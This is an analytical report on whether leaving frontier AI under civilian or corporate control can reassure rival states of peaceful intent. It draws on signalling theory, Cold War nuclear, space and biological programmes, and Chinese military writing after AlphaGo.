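# Civilian control of frontier AI as a signal of peaceful intent

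## What civilian control is supposed to tell a rival

Civilian control of frontier AI means that companies or civilian agencies, rather than armed forces or intelligence services, own and direct the development of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. It differs from civilian command of the military, under which generals answer to political leaders. In the United States, private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Washington security think tank CNAS, says commercial incentives will probably do much to shape how AI develops. The Chinese government sees these firms' products, prices and research papers, but it has to guess what the US government intends. The US government has the same problem with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

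A rival might take civilian control of frontier AI as a sign of peaceful intent. A state bent on dominating others would presumably want its strongest technology in its own hands, so a state that leaves that technology with companies, and runs no nationalised or classified programme, probably has no such aim. Whether this inference holds depends mostly on what a hostile state would have done in the same position.

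### What the rival fears

The fear concerns future systems more than present products. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) found common ground among the contributors to their RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. The contributors broadly described a system that performs valuable tasks at or beyond human level, across a general rather than narrow range, with some autonomy. Some writers expect that the first state with such a system will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. This advantage might come from new weapons, devastating cyberattacks or highly effective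 influence operations. At the extreme, a rival might fear for its survival as a state.

It is far from clear that any AI system could confer such an advantage. In a volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let its owner reliably disarm a nuclear power or defend perfectly against one. Nobody could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys or other means of delivery. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same volume that stability depends less on the facts about AGI than on what leaders believe about them. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the US research institute IAPS, similarly distinguishes whether American superintelligence would disempower China from whether China thinks it would. Mistaken beliefs could also calm a rival. IAPS notes that a larger share of influential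 people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will scale that far.

A frightened state might resort to preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Mueller's list of possible targets includes data centres, chip foundries, power supplies and researchers, and the means range from missiles to untraceable sabotage. Burdette and Demelash, in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, put the probability of war low in absolute terms, and think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that no obvious threshold marks the moment to strike. Reassurance would still be useful if nobody ever attacked,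 because a fearful state might develop AI more recklessly in order to keep up, a danger Patell and Guest mention.

The underlying problem is the security dilemma, in which policies that increase one state's security tend to decrease that of others. Robert Jervis (1978) gave the standard account in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. A peaceful state might fund an AGI project purely to avoid falling behind. Its rival, unable to see that motive, might then fund its own project, which would seem to confirm the first state's worry. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains how this process can lead states with fundamentally compatible goals into competition and even war. Jervis found cooperation more likely when being exploited does little harm. If a decisive strategic advantage is possible, AGI is an unpromising case, because an exploited state could lose everything.

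### Three meanings of "civilian"

People who call an AI programme civilian may be referring to who owns the developer, whom its work serves, or whether the work is secret. One does not determine the others. Lockheed, a private company, built the U-2 spy plane in secret for the Central Intelligence Agency in the 1950s. The US Department of Energy owns Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago whose physicists publish their results openly. A private software company may also publicly announce a contract with a defence ministry.

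A rival learns little from the fact that a developer is private. Patell and Guest observe that private defence contractors make many US military systems. The government could likewise buy strategically important AI from companies that remain independent of it.

### What the rival has to believe

For civilian control to reassure, the rival must accept three claims together:

- there is no hidden state programme;
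- the visible companies are not serving the military;
- the state could not quickly make them do so.

Doubt about any one of the three claims is enough to undermine the signal. For example, a rival that is 80% sure of each claim, and treats them as independent, is only about 51% sure of all three.

It is hard to prove that no hidden programme exists. Patell and Guest think that ruling out unknown, highly capable systems might require invasive measures, such as tracking large amounts of computing power across the country to check that there are no secret data centres. Espionage may provide some of this assurance without anyone's consent. IAPS expects China to watch American AI closely, and doubts that US security is good enough to stop it from following technical developments inside American projects. If so, Beijing might have fair grounds for thinking that no large secret effort exists, but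 it would be relying on its own spies and hardly at all on the fact that OpenAI is a company.

Military use of AI is also hard for a rival to judge from outside because it is closely intertwined with civilian use and hard to tell apart from it. The same model can summarise hospital records and intelligence reports. A rival may be able to count contracts, but an announced contract, while it shows that a relationship exists, is much weaker evidence of how the customer uses the model.

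Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that the broad abilities of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) make civilian AI easier to repurpose for military use, which makes another state's intentions harder to read. Even when conversion is technically easy, law, politics and unwilling staff can slow a government down. Mueller raises the possibility that Chinese leaders doubt the US government's ability to control and use AGI that an American company has built.

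Mueller's point suggests that civilian control could reassure Beijing in a different way, by convincing it that the American government would struggle to act on bad intentions even if it had them. This reassurance lasts only as long as the obstacles to government action do, so a rival planning for the 2030s has to consider whether they would survive a crisis.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Reassurance means lowering a rival's belief that a state intends to harm or dominate it. Stating peaceful intent is seldom enough, because a hostile government can just as easily do the same. A speech promising to use AI for the good of all nations is therefore cheap talk. A costly signal is more informative because a state with hostile aims would be less willing to send it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, specifies that a credible signal must be costly for a dishonest sender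 but need not be for an honest one.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, by creating a penalty they will suffer if they break their word, or sink costs, by incurring them at the outset. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) separates two properties behind this distinction, which are when the sender incurs the cost and whether its size depends on what the sender does later. Combining them gives four kinds of cost. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four to AI.

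| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Plain example | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only on breaking its word | A leader makes a public promise that voters will punish her for breaking | Public commitments to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A state builds a military base in an ally's territory | Large investments in testing facilities |
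| Installment costs | Later | No | The state pays for the upkeep of that base every year | Continuing verification, and accounting for AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can offset some of the cost | A state builds bomb shelters, which reduce its losses if it carries out a threat to fight | Investments in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

Quek also tested how people respond to each kind. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults, who read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory. The threat had cost X either nothing, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and participants judged how likely X was to carry it out. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so at both levels. The participants were members of the public judging a threat between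 imaginary countries, so the result applies only loosely to governments and to promises of peace, but it suggests that a small sacrifice may not increase trust at all.

Civilian control is hard to place in this scheme. A government makes a real sacrifice by leaving the work to companies if it believes a state project would reach AGI sooner. If it thinks companies are faster, it gives up nothing, and a government that wanted dominance would make the same choice. A rival would have to know which the government believes to judge what it is giving up.

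### Peaceful intent and resolve

Much of the theory of signalling grew out of the study of crises in which states wanted to look determined. A state signalling resolve wants its opponent to believe it cares enough about a dispute to fight, so it is tempted to exaggerate the conflict of interest. When a state signals peaceful intent, it is tempted to play that conflict down, because it is trying to convince the other side that their goals are compatible. Yoder argues that peaceful intent is systematically harder to signal, for reasons that bear directly on AI.

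The most serious is a shift in power. A state that expects to grow stronger has good reason to behave well while it is still weak, whatever it plans to do later. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s. American observers could learn little about China's intentions from its cooperation with US-led institutions, because a hostile China would also have cooperated to avoid containment and keep its economy growing. A state approaching AGI also expects to grow stronger, even if it is already the strongest in the world. Its restraint now may be weak evidence of how it would behave once nobody could restrain it.

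Signals of peaceful intent are also risky for honest states. A highly resolved government can threaten in public without facing the penalty for backing down, because it intends to carry out the threat, whereas a peaceful government that limits its own arms becomes more vulnerable to third parties as well as to the rival it hopes to calm. It also can't count on voters to enforce its promise, because the public tends to punish weakness more readily than toughness. Yoder cites experiments in which domestic penalties for breaking assurances were weaker than those for breaking threats, or absent. However, Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that found such penalties could make assurances credible.

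Washington may leave AI to companies because it wants to reassure Beijing, or because Americans generally leave technology to companies. The decision reveals much about US intentions towards Beijing only if it was made with Beijing in mind.

Scholars disagree about how serious these obstacles are. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a long dispute between offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, and theorists who think that peaceful states can always find a signal costly enough to convince and safe enough to send. Yoder holds that reassurance is difficult but possible. Patell and Guest are moderately hopeful because the rival does not need to be certain. It may already doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the other state is on course for one, or that the other state would use it to destroy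 its rivals, so a modest change in belief could be enough to keep it from extreme action.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how large such a change might be. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a rival starts with a 50% belief that the other state seeks dominance. It thinks that 90% of peaceful states would keep AI civilian, and that 70% of dominance-seeking states would do so too, because companies are good at building it. On seeing civilian control, the rival revises its belief that the other state seeks dominance to

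(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.80, or about 44%.

Now suppose the other state accepts a civilian programme with outside inspection. The rival thinks that 60% of peaceful states would agree to this but only 10% of dominance-seeking ones. The belief falls to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14%.

Fewer peaceful states would accept inspection than would keep AI civilian, but inspection is far more informative. A signal's strength depends on how likely a non-peaceful state is to send it relative to a peaceful one, and that ratio is 7 to 9 for civilian control and 1 to 6 for an inspected programme. It would take about seven independent signals as weak as civilian control to reduce the rival's suspicion as much as one inspected programme does. Seeing the same companies still in private hands each year would not provide those signals, because the observations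 are not independent.

The rival's starting belief also matters. A rival that begins at 80% ends at about 76% after seeing civilian control, and at 40% after seeing the inspected programme.

Under the same assumptions, only 10% of peaceful states would take AI out of civilian hands, against 30% of dominance-seeking ones, so a rival that saw a nationalised programme would raise its estimate of the chance that the state seeks dominance from 50% to 75%. A state would therefore lose much more trust by ending civilian control than the little it would gain by keeping it. Refusing inspection would raise the rival's estimate to about 69%, even though 40% of peaceful states would also refuse, perhaps to protect commercial secrets or to avoid exposing weaknesses to a third country.

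## 1945 to 1992: civilian nuclear, space and biological programmes

During the Cold War, several governments placed technologies of great military value under civilian bodies, and their rivals had to judge what this meant. Archives, defectors and official admissions have since revealed much about four such programmes: American atomic energy, American spaceflight, Indian nuclear research and Soviet pharmaceuticals. What rivals believed at the time can therefore be compared with the facts.

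### The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department supported and which would have kept a large military role in atomic energy. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the bill's military oversight as a threat to future research, and many of the project's scientists campaigned against the bill. Senator Brien McMahon offered a rival bill that put civilians in charge. President Truman signed McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946, and authority passed from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes as a board of five full-time civilians.

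The Act that Truman signed was less of a break with the Army than McMahon's first draft. While the bill was in committee, senators added a Military Liaison Committee, which gave the armed forces an official role in running the commission (Restricted Data, *Liminal 1946*, 2013). They also added a secrecy rule covering "restricted data", a category that included the design of atomic weapons and the production of their fuel. Anyone who passed on such data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

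The US Atomic Energy Commission was civilian only in its management. It was a state body that worked largely in secret and was responsible for military as well as peaceful nuclear technology, as President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* makes clear. It went on to make the country's nuclear weapons, and declassified American figures put the stockpile at nine in 1946, about 300 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960.

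Moscow could see much of this because Congress debated the bills in public. The Soviet news agency TASS reported on the debate and complained that some speakers wanted to frighten members of Congress with stories about Soviet science. Soviet intelligence also had agents inside the Manhattan Project, so Moscow hardly needed a statute to learn what the Americans were making.

Soviet public comment focused on the American nuclear monopoly. Time's *International Heads Up* quotes a writer in the Moscow magazine *New Times* who in 1945 mocked "atom democracy", the idea that sole possession of the bomb would help spread the American system. In June 1946 the US representative Bernard Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations. Seventeen days later the United States carried out the first nuclear test since the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of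 the Cold War*. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan that autumn as a device for keeping the monopoly and warned that the other side might obtain atomic bombs too.

Molotov objected to the United States having bombs that the Soviet Union lacked, and replacing generals with civilians did not change that. Statements like his suggest that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 failed to reassure Moscow, though he did not say so. The Soviet leadership was right that the United States would keep building bombs, but the United States did not attack during the four years when it alone had them.

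### Atoms for Peace, 1953

President Eisenhower made a more deliberate attempt at reassurance in December 1953. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, he proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material, which fuels both bombs and reactors, to an international agency for use in medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. This could have been a costly signal, because a state that gave up enough material would have less for weapons.

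The Soviet Union first publicly rejected the atomic pool plan in May 1954, in the party newspaper *Pravda*. The CIA memorandum *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* summarises the article, which complained that the plan would place only a small quantity of material under international control, called it a step towards intensifying the arms race, and insisted that a ban on atomic weapons come first. Molotov had already handed the Americans a draft declaration in Berlin in which the powers would renounce atomic and hydrogen weapons unconditionally. He also pointed out to the US secretary of state that reactors built for electricity would produce material for bombs, so the plan might spread the means of making them.

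*Pravda* had a point that the sacrifice was small. The American stockpile grew more than tenfold in the seven years after the speech, and a government planning that expansion could easily have spared a modest donation. But the Soviet alternative was a promise to renounce the bomb, which a government could make without intending to keep it. American critics had complained since 1946 that Soviet proposals for a ban omitted international control.

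Moscow eventually joined the negotiations that created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The historian David Holloway finds in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that Moscow wanted political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy worldwide. Joining was therefore poor evidence that the Soviet government had come to trust American intentions. The Soviet Union also supported India and other developing countries in opposing safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to stop nuclear material for peaceful use from going into weapons.

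### NASA and the reconnaissance satellites

The National Aeronautics and Space Act of July 1958 created a civilian agency, NASA, to explore space openly and for peaceful purposes, and left weapons and military operations with the Department of Defense. Eisenhower had already approved CORONA, a secret CIA and Air Force programme to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. CORONA satellites flew under the public name Discoverer, and the government described the flights as scientific and engineering experiments. The first film came back in August 1960, and the government did not declassify the programme until 1995.

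The civilian and military halves of the American space programme looked different from outside. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that early spy satellites usually had to fly over the poles, so that the Earth's rotation would bring new territory under the camera on each pass. For safety reasons, the United States launched them from Vandenberg in California, whereas most of NASA's more visible missions left from Florida. In 1969 an American analyst also concluded that anyone who knew the signs could usually tell from public information alone what type of spacecraft the Soviet Union had launched.

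Soviet officials do not seem to have been fooled by the Discoverer cover story. In 1962 they asked the United Nations to condemn spying from satellites, but they dropped the demand in 1963, by which time they had spy satellites of their own. Both governments had also considered military uses of the Moon, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that giving the US Moon landing to NASA, a civilian agency, helped to restrain the American military plans and kept most US exploration where the Soviet Union could watch it.

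The government also misused NASA's name. When Soviet forces shot down a U-2 spy plane in May 1960, NASA announced that one of its weather research aircraft was missing. Two days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that he had parts of the plane and the pilot, who was alive.

By the late 1970s NASA's civilian status did much less to reassure the Soviet Union. The agency was building the Space Shuttle, a reusable craft that could approach other objects in orbit. A vehicle that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and some Soviet analysts feared that the Shuttle might even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Shuttle in the ban. The Americans replied that they would never use it as a weapon, but they struggled to offer the Soviets a way to check.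 American officials had a similar worry about Soviet docking operations, and the talks failed. No one has shown that the Shuttle ever carried a weapon, though it carried secret military payloads on several flights.

### India's 1974 test

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, for which the United States provided heavy water. India promised to use it for peaceful purposes but accepted no inspections. The reactor started up in 1960, and India built a plant nearby to separate plutonium from its used fuel. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing that plutonium under the Rajasthan desert.

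India described this as a peaceful nuclear explosion and claimed to have kept its promise. The argument was not absurd at the time, because both superpowers had experimented with nuclear explosives for digging and mining. However, a nuclear device for moving earth is physically hard to tell from a bomb.

Foreign governments had known for years that a civilian programme could lead to a bomb. In 1963 US intelligence estimated that the early stages of the plutonium route were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". The State Department said in 1968 that the countries with the most developed peaceful programmes would be nearest to a bomb. Even so, the date of the test surprised the US government.

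Canada rejected India's explanation and ended its nuclear assistance. Pakistan, which had begun work on a bomb in 1972 after losing a war to India, also rejected it and intensified its work. Raja Ramanna, who had led the Indian team, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb. India's intentions in 1974 are less certain than his remark suggests. It did not test again until 1998 and was slow to build an arsenal, so it may have mainly wanted the option of building nuclear weapons.

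The main supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. American diplomats wanted to restrict three sensitive parts of the fuel cycle: uranium enrichment, the supply of heavy water, and the reprocessing of used fuel. Other members would promise only restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, but they agreed to sell nuclear technology only to buyers that accepted international safeguards, which CIRUS had never had.

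### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and possession of biological weapons, but its drafters deliberately left out verification. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections, and they would have been intrusive for laboratories and companies everywhere. Soon after signing, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for pharmaceuticals and microbiology. It produced medicines and vaccines, but it also developed weapons from plague, anthrax and smallpox. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people.

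Western governments could see Soviet institutes and factories, but a real pharmaceutical industry would have needed the same facilities. The biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz, whom Vaynman and Volpe quote, describes the capabilities for making biological weapons as "virtually identical" to those of defensive programmes and legitimate civilian enterprises. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while US officials suspected an accident at a nearby army laboratory. The United States later accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but could not prove it or describe the organisation behind most of the weapons work.

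Insiders revealed what satellites could not. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied everything. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed, and Alibek moved to the United States. The civilian label had helped hide a very large weapons effort for more than fifteen years.

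Soviet officials, in turn, did not believe that the United States had really given up biological weapons. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, and his government gave part of its main site, Fort Detrick, to cancer research. By Alibek's account, he and his colleagues thought such changes were a cover story like their own. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the American sites and found no weapons programme.

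### Distinguishability and integration

Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe ask why states can agree to limit some of them and not others. They describe each technology along two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. Outsiders judge it by the technology's physical properties, how far its civilian and military development overlap, how states deploy it, and how quickly civilian equipment can become military. When distinguishability is low, a rival needs more intrusive monitoring to detect cheating.

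Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. It is judged by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, with separate scores for the military and civilian sides. High integration makes monitoring more dangerous for the state that accepts it. An inspector in a drone factory, for example, may learn about other drones, the country's capacity for wartime production, and trade secrets.

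They coded 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. Five of these changed over time and count as two cases each, which makes 29 cases in total.

| Combination | Cases | What states managed to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2: long-range rockets after 1970; space technology before 1970 | Treaties, some of them relying on each side's own intelligence |
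| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Narrow treaties, sometimes with intrusive inspection |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Treaties with no inspection, or with tight limits on it |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology after 1953, space technology after 1970 | Almost nothing; the Biological Weapons Convention is the exception, and it has no verification |

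They call the last combination a "dead zone", because a rival needs close inspection to detect violations and the inspected state would risk too much by allowing it. Rockets show that a technology can move out of the dead zone. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States wanted to inspect both before agreeing to freeze missile numbers, but the Soviet Union refused and the proposal failed. By the 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets still stood on open pads at well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles.

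The method has several weaknesses. Many of the judgements are hard to reduce to "high" or "low", and the same two scholars scored both the technologies and how well each outcome fitted their theory. By their own account, five of the 29 cases neither support nor contradict the theory, and only two cases fall into the most favourable combination. To isolate the effect of technology, the study sets aside power, domestic politics and relations between rivals, which also affect whether a treaty succeeds.

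Chemical and biological technology are harder to explain. After 1953 both score as hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an intrusive inspection system, while the Biological Weapons Convention has none. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference by asking which concern weighed more in each negotiation. The chemical industry was mature, already heavily regulated and had few valuable secrets, so governments could persuade it to accept inspectors, whereas biotechnology companies had much more to protect. This explanation is plausible, but nobody could have predicted the difference from the scores alone.

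### When the civilian label was informative

The study concerns treaties, but its two dimensions also help explain the four cases. Distinguishability affects whether a rival can learn anything from the civilian label alone, and integration affects whether the state can safely let the rival inspect the programme.

NASA's civilian label was most informative in the 1960s. A civilian science satellite and a spy satellite needed different orbits and equipment, so the United States could not easily have disguised a large military programme as NASA's, and the Soviet Union could check for itself. Once the Shuttle could do both civilian and military work, Moscow could learn almost nothing from the label, even though NASA's legal status had not changed.

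Civilian and military nuclear technology were hard to tell apart throughout the period. The Atomic Energy Commission ran weapons and civilian research together, so its civilian status did not show what it was doing, and India's promise about CIRUS showed little more. But nuclear technology had few uses outside power stations and bombs, and a state could admit inspectors without exposing the rest of its armed forces. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its nuclear industry. It also recognised that inspections would let the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which reduced the Soviet incentive to attack. Without inspections, civilian ownership of West Germany's reactors would have done little to reassure the Soviet Union.

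Biopreparat's laboratories looked like those of any drug company, and inspecting such places thoroughly would have meant opening medical research and commercial biotechnology across the world to inspectors. Under those conditions, a civilian label benefits a hostile state more than a peaceful one, because the peaceful state has nothing to hide.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any sign of a military system's purpose would probably lie in its code, so a rival would need access to its workings to tell it from a civilian system. AI is also likely to spread through the armed forces and the economy, so states would fear that even a limited disclosure could expose other weapons or products. They suggest that governments focus on limiting how states use AI, though they accept that this allows a response only after the harm is done. Because AI might confer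 a decisive strategic advantage, that response could come too late.

Civilian AI can also be converted to military use faster than civilian nuclear technology. India needed a reactor, a reprocessing plant and more than a decade to get from a civilian agreement to a nuclear explosion. A developer can adapt a civilian model for a defence ministry with some further training, or by connecting it to different data.

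Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, is less pessimistic about one part of the problem, the computing power behind frontier AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places it somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain, housed in a large building that needs a lot of electricity and cooling, so a rival has a reasonable chance of seeing the site. But Daley accepts that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and that monitoring it closely could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power.

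Daley and Vaynman and Volpe disagree partly because they consider different things a rival might try to detect. Daley considers an agreement to declare large training runs, which requires a monitor to estimate their size, while Vaynman and Volpe ask whether anyone can identify their purpose. Civilian control is a claim about purpose and ownership, so Daley's argument does little to show that a rival could verify it. The size of training runs may also become a weaker guide to a model's performance, because developers can now improve performance by giving the model more computing power when it answers, without a new training run.

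The dead zone is probably better treated as a warning than as a finding about AI, because the study's 29 cases do not include AI. Its rules also exclude technologies that mainly improve other weapons, which fairly describes much military AI. The study scores semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but only in a list of excluded examples. States had little interest in limiting those technologies, so the absence of treaties is weak evidence about whether monitoring would have worked.

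The Atomic Energy Commission, NASA, India's atomic energy establishment and Biopreparat all belonged to governments, which could order them to do military work. A private company's owners and staff may be able to refuse such an order. The historical cases are therefore a better guide to how a rival would interpret a state-run "Manhattan Project" for AI than to how it interprets a private AI company.

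## 2016 to 2023: how Washington and Beijing viewed each other's AI companies

Private companies produced the AI systems that most impressed governments between 2016 and 2023. Few of these companies had large defence contracts yet, so the period gives a rough idea of how much private ownership alone led each government to trust the other's AI companies. If Beijing already regarded Google's technology as part of American power, the Pentagon's later deals with frontier developers did less damage to its trust. The same applies to Washington's view of companies such as Baidu and Alibaba.

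### AlphaGo in Chinese military writing

In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the Chinese board game Go, defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. In May 2017 it defeated China's champion, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, China. DeepMind was a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. AlphaGo was a civilian research project, but the Wuzhen match was still politically awkward. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) reports that Chinese censors banned websites from streaming it live, perhaps because Google had left the Chinese market in 2010 over censorship and cyber espionage.

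China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), held high-level seminars on AlphaGo after the first match. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) found that a game was now shaping the ideas about AI of PLA strategists, who had traditionally studied other countries' wars. A Chinese commentary quoted in the paper compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. Some strategists concluded that AI could eventually help commanders plan operations, and that human decisions might become too slow for the battlefield.

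*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, examines all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database that have both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined.

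The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo's technical principles and military potential. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, wrote elsewhere in 2016 that he had drawn inspiration from AlphaGo and Deep Green, a Pentagon research programme meant to help commanders predict the results of their decisions. He warned that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up, because it might not have time to do so during a war.

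Hu treated Google's game-playing program AlphaGo and a Pentagon project as evidence of the same trend. But his question was mainly technical. A method for planning moves could be useful to the PLA whoever had invented it, so even an officer who was certain that Google would never work for the Pentagon would have had good reason to study AlphaGo.

### Google as a measure of American power

The political scientist Jenny Wenquan Xiao's 2025 Columbia University dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, examines more directly how states judge each other's technology by what private firms can do. One of the papers uses a dataset of more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to estimate the effect of AlphaGo's release in 2016. Xiao applies the synthetic control method, which builds a comparison case from a weighted mix of cases that the event did not affect.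 The researcher chooses weights that make the mix closely match the affected case before the event, then treats any later gap between the two as the event's effect.

Xiao concludes that AlphaGo caused a significant increase in the PLA's publications on military AI, and calls AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. From a close reading of the texts, Xiao also concludes that the Chinese military took DeepMind's capabilities as a signal of American AI power. In a passage that Patell and Guest quote, Xiao writes that Chinese military researchers viewed private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities".

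AlphaGo's own effect is hard to measure because several other events happened at about the same time. In late 2014 the US defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, introduced the Third Offset, a strategy that Chinese analysts understood as using AI to preserve the American military lead. In October 2016 the White House published plans for AI research, which many Chinese strategists saw as a sign that Washington was making AI a national priority. The Lancaster study dates the rapid growth of Chinese interest to 2015 and 2016. A synthetic control can isolate AlphaGo's effect only if these other events affected the comparison cases in the same way.

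Chinese readers saw AlphaGo alongside an announced Pentagon strategy, and never saw American companies working on AI while the US government stayed out of the field. It was therefore reasonable to ask what the Pentagon might do with a company's results.

Xiao's finding is more about capabilities than intentions. Someone can count Google's technology as part of American power without believing that Google takes orders from Washington or that Washington is hostile. Kania, an American analyst, also described AlphaGo as a demonstration of American AI, although the laboratory that built it was in London. But private ownership would reassure Beijing only if Chinese officers found a capability less threatening in Google's hands than in the Pentagon's. If Xiao is right, they gave little weight to that difference.

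Openly published articles are an imperfect guide to what Chinese leaders thought. The Lancaster study warns that its 140 articles do not represent the military's official position, and people who write about military AI tend to favour more of it. An alarming account of American progress may also help an author argue for funding. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that many experts still worried that the PLA was behind the US military. He cautions that some of these experts lacked access to secret information, and that censorship may have affected what they published.

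### Military-civil fusion

American officials could point to China's declared policy of military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology, firms and staff between its civilian economy and its armed forces. In early 2017 the Communist Party set up a commission under Xi Jinping to direct the policy. That July the government published a national AI plan, which aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 and included fusion among its six main tasks. The plan called for regular coordination between research institutes, universities, companies and the military industry.

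Several Chinese organisations already had both civilian and military ties. Kania reports that iFlytek, a speech recognition company, obtained a licence to do business with the PLA in 2014. Hikvision, a surveillance company under a state-owned defence electronics group, supplied video technology that the PLA used to record and analyse training exercises. Li Deyi chaired the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence while serving as a PLA major general.

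Chinese law gave American officials another reason for suspicion. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect the same year, requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. Neither provision requires a company to develop weapons. American accounts sometimes went further than the statutes. For example, American Security Project's *Code War* (2023) described Chinese firms as obliged to support military development.

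American officials based their argument on the Party's power over companies as well as on the law. In September 2019 Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, argued that firms such as Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had no real ability to refuse if the Party asked for help. On this view, it hardly matters whether a Chinese AI company has private shareholders or military customers, because the state can use its technology whenever it chooses.

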